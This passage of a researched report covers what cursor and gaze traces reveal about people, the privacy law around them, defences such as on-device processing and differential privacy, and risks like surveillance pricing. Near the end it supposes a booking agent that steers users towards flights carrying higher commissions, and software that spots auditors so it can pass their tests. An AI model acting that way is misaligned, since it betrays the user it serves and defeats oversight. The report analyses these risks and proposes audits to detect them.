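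Eye movements can identify people too. Grandhi and Samet (2025), in *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality*, trained networks on recordings of 407 people wearing headsets. The networks picked the right person up to 97 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent for random guessing. The training and test clips came from the same round of recording, so the networks may have learned how the headset sat on each person that day. On recordings made 26 months later, accuracy fell as low as 1.78 percent for some tasks. It rose above 95 percent again once the researchers added recent recordings to the training data.

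Age and gender are harder to infer. In *My Mouse, My Rules*, Leiva, Arapakis and Iordanou (2021) asked people to choose something to buy from a page of Google results. They recorded one visit per person, with an average of only 25 cursor positions. A neural network written in five lines of code then predicted whether each person was 18 to 35 or 36 to 66, and whether they were male or female.

In *Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking*, He, McKay and colleagues (2026) tried to infer personality from the gaze of people picking their five favourite objects in a museum's app. Their program guessed whether each person had scored low, medium or high on each of five traits, such as extraversion. The table gives the program's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

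| What the program guessed | People | Result | Result without the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, from the cursor | 1,467 | 67% correct | 55%, by always guessing the younger group |
| Gender, from the cursor | 1,467 | 65% correct | 59%, by always guessing male |
| Personality, for people in the training data | 25 | F1 of 73 to 78% | About 33% |
| Personality, for new people | 25 | F1 of 63 to 74% | About 33% |

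The improvement for gender was not statistically significant on this measure. Leiva and colleagues tested the network on about 147 people, so each of their percentages has a margin of error of about eight points. They suspect that some earlier studies reported better results because the same person's records appeared in both the training and the test data.

A program trained on someone's gaze data can identify that person and return their score without learning how extraverts look at things. When the researchers in the personality study tested their program on new people, it performed worse, and its results varied widely between test groups of only about five people each, with standard deviations of 8 to 25 points. The result suggests that gaze contains some information about personality, but it doesn't show how well a program could assess a stranger.

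Headset privacy research has also focused on identifying people. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 62 papers that inferred private information from headset wearers' movements, including eye movements. Of these, 49 tried to recognise people, eight dealt with health, eight with demographics, seven with mental or emotional states, and only three with behaviour, intentions or preferences. But the same data can often serve several purposes. A developer can turn a program that recognises people into one that guesses their gender by training it on different labels.

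### Health, emotion and more speculative inferences

Evidence about health and emotion depends more on what people were doing. Leiva and colleagues cite two studies that detected neurodegenerative disorders from cursor movements. They also cite an experiment in which online shoppers' emotional arousal was related to how long their cursor movements lasted and how often the movements changed speed. Other researchers have used gaze to tell experts from novices in fields such as chess and surgery.

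*The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) lists studies that link gaze to sexual preference, body mass index, health and mental workload, depending on what people are looking at. A gaze record of someone comparing flights would probably reveal much less, because that person isn't looking at pictures of food or potential partners. A headset that records gaze all day could capture many more revealing reactions.

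Even when search records are truly linked to a health condition, they can be a poor basis for judging whether one person has it. Suppose 1 percent of a site's visitors have a condition, and a program flags 80 percent of them and 20 percent of everyone else. Only about 4 percent of the people it flags would have the condition. A doctor could follow up with a proper test, but an advertiser or insurer might act without one.

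In *EyeSpy*, Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026) suggest that an app could show people cues about short-term loans and infer money worries from long looks, or show cues about dieting and infer distress about body image. They did not test either inference. People may look at a loan advertisement for a long time for other reasons, but a company that wrongly treats them as short of money can still harm them.

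### How the law treats traces

In European law, the rules for these records depend mostly on how a company uses them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a cursor log is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, so a company needs a legal basis to keep it. Stricter rules apply when a company processes biometric data, which can include data about behaviour, to identify someone. A booking site would therefore face the stricter rules if it used a cursor log to recognise visitors by how they move the cursor, but not if it used the log just to improve its layout. The stricter rules also cover information about health and sexual orientation, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes information a company can deduce indirectly from other data.

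The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban doesn't extend to shops.

In the United States, protection varies by state. Illinois's biometric privacy law lists fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand and face, but not gaze paths or cursor movements. California's consumer privacy law counts keystroke patterns as biometric if they contain identifying information. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, but California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A mood inferred from a cursor path would therefore probably not count as neural data in California, though it could still be ordinary personal information.

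In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It covers brain signals as well as other data, such as eye movements, that companies can use to infer mental states.

Lawsuits in the United States have focused on session replay, which lets a website's owner reconstruct what a visitor did on a page. Microsoft's version, Clarity, captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, according to the law firm Vedder's note *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation et al*. Ashley Popa sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, naming Microsoft and the owner of a pet supply site that used Clarity. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case. Judge Jed Rakoff wrote in *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that she lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, which requires a concrete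 injury.

Popa had compared her injury to two wrongs that courts have long recognised: intrusion into private affairs and public disclosure of private facts. The court rejected both comparisons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Defeats 'Session Replay' Lawsuit at Ninth Circuit* (2025). It found that Popa had identified nothing embarrassing or otherwise private in what Clarity collected. In a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Prevails In Privacy Battle Over 'Session Replay'*, the court compared the software to a shop assistant who watches customers to see which aisles are popular.

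Popa's lawyers argued that the law has long protected people's right to go about their affairs unobserved, whether or not those affairs are sensitive. MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms* reports that the ruling stood and that the Third Circuit rejected a similar claim against GameStop. Inside Privacy's *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim* describes an October 2025 decision in which a federal court in California applied the *Popa* ruling to a case about device fingerprints, technical details that help a site recognise a device. But Dempsey, in *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing*, considers the Ninth Circuit slightly more restrictive than some other federal appeals courts.

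These rulings make it harder to sue in federal court, but they don't establish that session replay is lawful. State courts have their own rules on who can sue. The *Popa* ruling also concerned what the software had collected. Someone whose cursor record had led a company to infer an illness might have a stronger case, but would first have to find out about the inference. *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that plaintiffs rarely have evidence of additional harm when they file, and predicts that most or all such cases in the Ninth Circuit will fail.

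### Recording people at work

A company that wants to train AI agents to use office software needs examples of people using it, and could get them by recording its own employees' screens, clicks, cursor movements and keystrokes while they work. Employees are less free to refuse than visitors to a website, who can leave. Regulators in Europe therefore generally doubt that employees' consent is freely given, so employers there usually need another legal basis for the recording.

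Removing names from the recordings would not make them anonymous. If matching recordings to people had an error rate of 5 percent, an employer with 1,000 staff could narrow an unnamed recording down to about 50 people, and a list of who was working at that hour might narrow it to one. The employer could also reuse the recordings to measure how fast people work or how often they pause. In the EU, the AI Act would prohibit the employer from inferring frustration from how people type or move, but the employer could still penalize someone for working slowly, since that requires no inference about emotion.

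As a safeguard, an employer that records work to train an agent could store the list of actions and discard the cursor's movements. An agent that learns to process invoices needs a record of a person opening the invoice, copying the total and pasting it into a form, but it has little use for exactly how the cursor moved between those steps. Discarding the movements would remove most of the information that Li and colleagues used. The list would still show what the person did and when, and the screen recordings might include private messages.

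### Keeping the trace on the device

Ibragimov and colleagues divide defences into those that act before the sensor records anything, those that act on live data before apps receive them, and those that act on stored data. Only the first kind protects people from the maker of the device. Covering the eye-tracking camera is one example, but it also makes eye tracking useless. Only three of the 50 papers on defences in their review took this approach.

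If people trust their own device, it can process the trace and keep it from everyone else. For the traveller, this could work as follows:

1. The browser records which cells the traveller opens and for how long.
2. A program on the laptop uses the record to update its estimate of how much layovers bother the traveller.
3. The program deletes the record.
4. The agent asks the airline for flights with layovers under two hours.

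The airline sees the traveller's request but not the trace of their search. The request still reveals some of the traveller's preferences, but the airline needs that information to find a suitable flight. Keeping the trace on the traveller's laptop loses no accuracy if the laptop can run the same program that a company would have run on its servers. However, the company loses the chance to learn from many travellers at once.

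Headset makers differ in how much gaze data they give apps. According to Maynard and colleagues, the Meta Quest Pro and the Varjo XR-4 can give apps raw gaze data. Samsung's Galaxy XR lets apps request coarse or fine data. Apple's Vision Pro gives apps only events, such as which item the wearer has selected, and not a continuous record of gaze.

Withholding gaze data from apps may not stop them from learning where a headset wearer is looking. Many headsets save computing power by drawing only the part of the scene the wearer is looking at in full detail. Maynard and colleagues exploited this with an app that moves an invisible object across the scene. The object takes a lot of computing power to draw in full detail, so the frame rate changes when it passes the spot where the wearer is looking, and the app can locate that spot by recording the frame rate.

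The average error was 4.4 degrees horizontally and 2.9 vertically on the Quest Pro, and 4.0 and 3.2 degrees on the Varjo. Headset eye trackers typically have errors of 2 to 3 degrees. The researchers did not test the attack on the Vision Pro, although it has the two features the attack requires. They also built a detector that reliably recognised the attack (F1 score of up to 0.99), but an attacker who knew about the detector might avoid detection by moving the object differently.

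Some experimental eye trackers use a camera without a lens, either to avoid forming a recognisable picture of the eye or to save space. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) examines how far someone could still identify people from the output when the system always uses the same known optical pattern.

### Releasing summaries

A device can also send a summary instead of the full record. For the traveller, this might be the share of time spent on each attribute, such as 52 percent on layovers. The summary omits the cursor's path, and it hides how fast the traveller reads because it gives shares rather than total times.

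Summaries of this kind may be nearly as useful as raw logs. Chang and colleagues predicted preferences from them, and raw logs did not help in the PERSONAJUDGE experiment. But a summary limits later research, because nobody can calculate a feature that it left out.

Recording less data has a similar effect. The University of Luxembourg describes follow-up research which concluded that search engines could still get useful information by recording only the interesting parts of cursor movements. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* cites a study in which recording gaze less often and less precisely made it harder to identify people.

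### Adding noise

Leiva and colleagues wrote a browser extension that disguises cursor movements by inserting a false position after each real one. They measured its effect by the probability that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Records | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| With noise, network trained on original records | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
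| With noise, network retrained on noisy records | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Noise of about a quarter of a pixel was enough to defeat the original network. That is far too little to hide where the cursor went, so the network probably failed because the altered records differed from its training data. Such small shifts would hardly affect dwell times, so the records would remain nearly as useful to a website. But a company that knew about the extension could retrain its network and would then guess gender almost as well as before.

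Many studies of headset privacy have the same weakness, in that they consider only attackers who are unaware of the defence. This was true of 26 of the 50 defence papers in the review by Ibragimov and colleagues, and just five tested both unaware and informed attackers. Informed attackers consistently did better.

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows the method. When each device adds its own noise, the guarantee is that for any two possible records *x* and *x′* and any output *y*,

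P(*y* | *x*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*y* | *x′*)

If ε is small, someone who sees the output learns little about which record produced it. If ε is 1, any output is at most about 2.7 times as likely under one record as under another.

Suppose the traveller's laptop reports how long they looked at layovers. It could do so in three steps:

1. Cap the time at 10 seconds, so that no two records can differ by more than 10.
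2. Draw random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 10/ε.
3. Add the noise to the time and send only the total.

With ε at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 seconds. If one traveller looked at layovers for 4.9 seconds and another for 1 second, their noisy reports would be in the right order only about 60 percent of the time. The reports would be almost useless to an agent serving one person. But the average of 10,000 such reports would have an error of about 0.14 seconds, which is accurate enough for a site deciding whether to display layovers more prominently. If travellers trusted the site with their true times and the site added noise only to the published average, the error would be about 0.0014 seconds.

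Continuous gaze data are harder to protect because successive readings are similar. A device that takes 60 readings per second records about 30 while an eye rests on one cell for half a second. If the device adds independent noise to each reading, an attacker can average them and reduce the noise by a factor of about 5.5. Under differential privacy, 30 releases that each have an ε of 1 can have a combined ε of 30, which guarantees almost no privacy. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* makes the same point about correlated data, and researchers have developed versions of differential privacy that account for this correlation.

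Noise can also be unpleasant for the user if it affects a live display. Ibragimov and colleagues found that only 10 of 30 papers on defences that act before or during live use included a user study.

### Deleting records quickly

A short retention period limits how much a thief, a court or a future owner of the company can obtain. It also makes records from different times harder to connect. Grandhi and Samet's results suggest that old gaze recordings may be a poor way to identify someone two years later. But a company that keeps recording can update the model it uses to identify people, and deleting the old records won't help if it keeps that model.

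Deletion is a bigger problem for an agent that makes decisions its user rarely faces. If the traveller books three trips a year and the agent deletes every trace after 30 days, it will usually have none left when it books the next one. It could instead keep a conclusion, such as "avoids layovers over three hours", which is useful and fairly harmless. But the statements that a program such as the General User Model writes about its user may be more sensitive than the screenshots they came from, so a retention limit should cover them too.

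### Can people consent to inferences they can't foresee?

Participants in Chang and colleagues' study agreed to have their cursor and gaze recorded, and the researchers stored no video. But they warn that their results might encourage companies to track people without consent. *From Gaze to Data* (2025) raises similar concerns about using gaze in generative AI, because gaze can reveal emotions and medical conditions.

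Asking for permission only partly protects people. A traveller who lets a site record their cursor "to improve our service" may expect it to find out which buttons are confusing, but probably not to estimate their age. Neither they nor the site can know what a better model will infer from the same record in five years. People also care about the kind of inference. Leiva and colleagues cite a study in which people were more concerned about advertisements targeted by age, gender or race than by interests. Permission to learn someone's taste in flights therefore shouldn't count as permission to learn everything else the record contains.

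There is some force to the argument that using this information to serve people better adds little risk, because websites already collect it. Leiva and colleagues say that people have no easy way to opt out of cursor tracking and that it works even in a browser's private mode. If a site already keeps the log, an agent that reads it on the traveller's behalf gives the site no new data.

But the reply holds only if the existing collection is acceptable, and people who never noticed it haven't accepted it. New uses also give companies a reason to record more data, keep it longer and connect it to a name. Unlike the court's shop assistant, who sees a customer in one shop and soon forgets them, a company can store a cursor log indefinitely, combine it with logs from other sites and search it again whenever a new method appears.

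Consent would mean more if it covered particular uses. A booking agent could ask to use a trace to choose flights, promise not to infer health, age or mood from it, and delete it after updating its estimate of the traveller's preferences. The traveller could understand that agreement without knowing what else a model could infer. But they couldn't check whether the company kept its promise, so the agreement would depend on outside audits or on keeping the trace on their own device.

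## Can search traces be used to manipulate people?

A booking site could keep a promise not to infer anyone's age or health and still use their search trace against them. If the trace shows that a traveller has stopped comparing flights, an agent could use that to decide when to finish the booking, but a seller could use it to raise the fare. A site could also time a sales prompt to signs of hesitation, or train an assistant on data about people's attention and end up changing what they want. The evidence is strongest for pricing, where economists have a worked-out theory and regulators have seen some of the tools, and weakest for assistants that change preferences.

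### Charging more to people who stop comparing

Surveillance pricing means using personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. Most research on it concerns sellers who estimate how much a buyer is willing to pay. Marstaller (2026), in *Privacy in Search Markets*, instead analyses sellers who estimate a buyer's "willingness to walk", meaning how readily the buyer will look at another offer. A search trace could reveal this fairly directly, since it records how long someone searches and how many pages they open.

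Suppose the traveller now needs a hotel room. Each hotel is worth between $0 and $500 to them, with every value equally likely, and they learn a hotel's value and price only by opening its page. There are many hotels, and filling an empty room costs them nothing. If all hotels charge the same price, someone for whom opening a page costs *c* dollars should stop at the first hotel worth at least *z*, where

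*c* = (500 − *z*)² / 1,000

Under Weitzman's rule, *z* is $400 for buyers whose search cost is $10, so those who stop at a hotel value it at $400 to $500. If that hotel charges $1 more than its rivals, it loses the 1 percent of them who were closest to leaving. For buyers whose search cost is $40, *z* is $300 and the same increase loses only half a percent. Hotels that know a buyer's search cost therefore charge $500 − *z*, the price at which a small increase would lose as much revenue from buyers who leave as it would gain from those who stay.

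If half of all buyers have each search cost, the model gives these results:

| | Search cost $10 | Search cost $40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price if hotels know the search cost | $100 | $200 | $150 |
| Price if hotels can't tell | $133 | $133 | $133 |
| Buyer's net benefit if hotels know | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Buyer's net benefit if hotels can't tell | $267 | $167 | $217 |

A buyer who opens one page and stops scrolling would look like someone with a search cost of $40, so hotels would quote $200 instead of $133. Buyers would lose $17 on average and hotels would gain the same amount, because everyone would still book a room. But people who compare a lot would pay less when hotels can recognise them, and Marstaller points out that these may be people with more time than money.

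The trace can affect prices even if it is sometimes wrong. If it classifies 80 percent of buyers correctly, the two prices become $111 and $167, and the average is $139. Someone who usually compares carefully but stops to answer the phone might pay $56 more than an otherwise identical buyer.

The results are less clear when search costs are so high that some people give up. In the example, anyone with a search cost above $62.50 would stay away if hotels knew their search cost, because the price would exceed their expected gain. Hiding search costs brings some of these people back, which raises the total benefit to buyers and sellers. But because they are the least likely to leave over a high price, they raise the shared price for everyone else. Marstaller proves that consumers as a group can end up better or worse off, and that they would do best if sellers learned only whether a person's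 search cost was above a certain cutoff.

These results are theoretical and assume that every seller sees the same information about a buyer. They also don't apply to all personalised prices. Marstaller notes that when competing firms estimate willingness to pay instead, they may undercut each other for individual customers, which can leave consumers better off.

### What sellers are known to do

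Much of the public information about these tools comes from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. FTC (2025) summarises documents from six companies that supply pricing and marketing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The six companies had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops and travel companies.

A footnote mentions mouse movements as something from which a tool might infer a shopper's intentions or product preferences. The main text adds that some tools can record how far people scroll and whether they highlight a product's name with the mouse, but it doesn't describe any case in which a company used such data to set a price. The agency's press release went further by listing mouse movements among the details that retailers use to set "targeted, tailored" prices, as reported in PYMNTS's *FTC Urges Continued Research Into 'Surveillance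 Pricing'*.

Many of the staff's examples are hypothetical, such as a retailer inferring financial sensitivity from someone sorting products by price, or inferring from a choice of fast delivery that a parent is in a hurry and cares less about cost. Several suppliers said that their tools raised revenue by 2 to 5 percent or profit margins by 1 to 4 percent. These figures provide little evidence of a trace's value, because they come from the suppliers themselves and some of the tools set prices for whole groups of shops.

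The FTC published the summaries on a 3–2 vote. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the majority had rushed to publish them after receiving documents for only a couple of months. Ferguson has since become chairman and continued the work. In October 2026 the agency ordered nine companies, including Delta, JetBlue, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

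Delta said that it had never used personal data to target individual customers with fares and had no plans to, according to *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal* (Durbin, 2026). JetBlue said that it doesn't set individual prices from browsing history.

Journalists and officials have documented prices that depend on data other than search traces. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a reporter who changed a browser's location and found that New York hotel rooms cost more for people in San Francisco than for people in Phoenix. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a case about app prices that depended on whether the shopper was inside the shop. A whistleblower from a ride-hailing company said that its app charged people more when their phone battery was low. None of these cases involved a record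 of how someone searched, and Smalley describes the public evidence on surveillance pricing as limited. Sellers have the tools and the motive to base prices on search traces, but it is unknown how often they do, if at all.

### Prompts timed to hesitation

FTC staff give a hypothetical example of a betting site that responds when a visitor lingers on the homepage or moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab. The site shows a pop-up about popular sporting events to keep the visitor there and encourage a bet. The suppliers' actual clients included online casinos and sports betting companies. Other tools can reorder a shopper's search results in response to what the shopper is doing.

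The staff give no figures on how well such prompts work. The closest laboratory evidence is from the gaze-timed interruptions of moral judgments, which moved choices by about two percentage points in Falandays and Spivey's full data. Their participants had no money at stake and saw no sales message, so a real prompt could have a smaller or larger effect.

A program would also have to recognise hesitation, and even the best gaze feature in Papadopoulos and colleagues' image study did so only moderately well. A site relying on a signal of that quality would show many prompts to people who had already decided. The site might use it anyway, because an unnecessary pop-up costs almost nothing. If a prompt persuaded 2 percent of a million hesitant visitors to place a bet, the site would gain 20,000 bets.

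There is field evidence that the order of products matters, but it doesn't come from reordering products when someone hesitates. If Ursu's result for list position also holds in that case, reordering would influence people mainly by changing which pages they open.

A site could measure the effect of a hesitation prompt by showing it to a random half of the people who hesitate. It should also track what happens after the sale, such as cancellations, because sales alone don't show whether people wanted what they booked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hesitant travellers book without a prompt and 120 of 1,000 book with one. If cancellations are equally common in both groups, the prompt may have helped 20 people make up their minds. If the prompted group has 15 more cancellations the next day, the prompt mostly pushed people into bookings they didn't want.

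### Assistants that create the preferences they report

An assistant could change people's preferences even if nobody designed it to. Suppose the traveller likes two airlines, X and Y, equally, and whichever one the assistant lists first gets 60 percent of their looking time. By chance, the assistant lists X first. The traveller looks more at X, so the assistant infers that they prefer it and keeps listing it first. If it had started with Y, it would have inferred a preference for Y.

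The bookings could seem to confirm the mistake. If listing an airline first has as much effect as longer viewing had in the laboratory, the traveller will book X about 54 times out of 100. They might join X's loyalty scheme, get used to its airports, and then come to prefer it. The assistant's report would then be correct, but only because the assistant had listed X first.

With many users, an assistant trained to increase dwell time can systematically test which presentations hold attention longest. An assistant trained to predict choices poses a subtler risk. It can improve its score by learning what people like, but also by making them easier to predict, for instance by showing the same few airlines every time.

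The evidence covers only parts of this process. The gaze experiments measured choices made immediately afterwards. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users what they wanted to see, but didn't test whether the algorithm had changed what they wanted. A direct test would randomly assign people to assistants that favour different airlines for several months, then have everyone choose from the same flights, listed in random order. If the groups chose differently, that would show the assistants had shaped their preferences.

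Even that result wouldn't show that an assistant had manipulated anyone. If people form many of their preferences while choosing, as Slovic argues, any ordering of the options and any explanation of them will have some influence. An assistant that explains what a self-transfer involves may turn a traveller against flight A, and the traveller would probably be glad to have known. A more useful test is whether people still accept the influence once they know the relevant facts and how the assistant chose what to show them.

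### Whose interest the agent serves

A platform that pays for an agent may have different goals from the agent's user. Suppose the platform earns $15 more in commission on flight A than on flight B, and values a dollar of commission as much as a dollar of benefit to the traveller. Its agent will recommend A even when A is worse for the traveller, as long as the difference is less than $15. A traveller who loses $12 on each of ten trips loses $120 in total, although each recommendation looked reasonable.

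A search trace makes this kind of steering easier. A traveller who goes back and forth between two flights probably values them about equally, and so is less likely to notice or mind a push towards one. A loyal agent would use the same hesitation to decide when to ask the traveller a question.

Platforms don't always side with sellers. Marstaller notes that Amazon knows a great deal about how its customers search but doesn't share this with the independent sellers on its site. He also cites an estimate that Amazon gives consumers' interests substantial weight relative to sellers' profits. A platform that depends on repeat customers has a reason to treat them well, but less reason to spare them losses they can't see. If users paid for the agent, the platform would depend less on commissions, though it could still collect them.

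### Hiding and faking a search

People who suspect a site uses their searches against them may try to hide those searches. In Marstaller's model, this fails if sharing data is voluntary. Suppose everyone in the hotel example starts by refusing and pays $133. Buyers with a search cost of $10 can get the $100 price by sharing their data, so they do. Hotels then know that anyone who still refuses has a search cost of $40, and charge them $200. The result is the same as if hotels could see everyone's data. Marstaller mentions that most people accept cookies, which fits this account but could have many other explanations.

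Buyers could also fake searches to get a lower price. A buyer with a search cost of $40 per page would save $100 by passing for a keen comparer, so opening two extra pages would be worth the $80 of effort. If hotels expected this and gave the low price only to people who opened three extra pages, faking would take more effort than it saved. But real comparers would then have to spend $30 of effort each to prove they were genuine. If software could generate convincing clicks for free, everyone would look like a keen comparer, and hotels would have to go back to charging everyone $133.

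Fake searches would also mislead an agent trying to help. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, opening the layover cell raised the probability that a traveller cares about layovers from 50 to 75 percent. If half of all traces were fake, and half of the fake ones included opening that cell regardless of the traveller's taste, the same observation would raise the probability only to 64 percent. A traveller could avoid this by keeping the real trace on their own device and sending the site a fake one.

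Letting an agent do the searching may be a better defence. If opening a page costs the agent the equivalent of 10 cents, and hotels can't tell who it works for, the price in the model falls to $10. Real prices wouldn't fall nearly that far, because hotels spend money to provide rooms. The agent would have to know the traveller's tastes well enough to judge each hotel, so the traveller would have to trust it with the information they were hiding from the hotels.

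### The case for using traces

The same records can protect people. If flight A requires a self-transfer and the trace shows that the traveller never opened the details that mention it, an agent could warn them before they pay. Without the trace, it would have to warn everyone or no one. If one traveller in five had missed the self-transfer, four out of five general warnings would be unnecessary, and people might learn to dismiss them. The agent would be less able to tell who needs the warning if the page showed everything at once, because it couldn't be sure what each traveller had read.

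Traces can also save people from answering questions, as eye movements did in Yang and colleagues' laptop study. A booking agent might do the same for its user, but the evidence that traces help predict later choices is much weaker outside that kind of questionnaire.

Some people also gain from targeted offers. FTC staff describe a pharmacy that sends discount codes to infrequent customers but not to regular ones, who would probably buy anyway. The infrequent customers therefore pay less than the most loyal ones.

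### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to ban the use of traces for pricing. In November 2026, New York City's council voted 44–5 to ban surveillance pricing, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, lists browsing history among the data that companies use to set these prices. Smalley reports that Seattle, New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already have similar laws, and that a New York State bill passed in June was still waiting for the governor's signature. Some of these laws may be narrower, since MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) describes New Jersey's as a ban for groceries.

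Marstaller's results support restricting how sellers use search data rather than relying on consent, because sellers end up knowing everything when sharing is voluntary. But a ban would raise the price for people who compare a lot, from $100 to $133 in the hotel example. A hotel might also get around the ban by setting its price at $200 for everyone and giving those people a $100 discount, which would reproduce the personalised prices exactly. New York City's bill exempts "bona fide" discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent, so its effect will depend heavily on how officials interpret those words.

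Under a ban on personalised prices, a site could still personalise the order of its results. It could charge everyone the same price for each room but show the most expensive hotels first to people who usually stop searching early. To prevent this, lawmakers would also have to restrict the use of search traces for ranking, which could rule out helpful rankings.

The FTC has proposed that businesses disclose personalised pricing. Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) explains that the policy would cover prices based on inferences such as how likely someone is to comparison shop. Where customers expect a uniform price, a business would have to tell them clearly that the price is personalised and on what basis. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC seeks public comment on proposed policy statement regarding personalized pricing* describes one practice the agency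 considers misleading, in which a business raises a customer's price because the customer seems unlikely to shop around, and the customer mistakes that price for a loyalty discount. Durbin's *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026) reports Ferguson's statement that the agency lacks the authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances.

Disclosure would help people who respond to it by looking elsewhere. But the buyers in Marstaller's model already know how sellers have classified them, and in the hotel example they still pay more on average. Comparing sellers is expensive for a buyer with a search cost of $40, and a notice doesn't lower that cost. Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) reports that the organization and other consumer groups have told the FTC that disclosure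 isn't enough.

A duty of loyalty would require an agent's provider to put the user's interests first, as the law requires of trustees. Unlike a pricing ban, it would also cover steering and prompts. But a breach would be hard to prove. A user who loses $12 on a booking is unlikely to notice or sue, and the provider can usually give some reason for its recommendation. Courts would also have to decide what the user's interest was when the user's instruction, past bookings and search trace suggested different flights.

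Auditors could supply some of the missing proof by running an agent repeatedly with the same trace and flights but swapping the airlines' commissions. If its recommendation follows the commission, the agent isn't loyal. To test pricing, auditors could have test shoppers search for the same room in different ways, much as the reporter did by changing the browser's location. Neither test requires real customers, but a company could pass both if its software detected the auditors.

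Detecting whether a page's layout steers real people takes more data. If the flight listed first gets 54 percent of bookings when two flights are equally good, an auditor who randomises the order would need about 1,200 bookings to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. One traveller could never collect that many, so a regulator would have to require platforms to randomise a small share of their pages and hand over the results.
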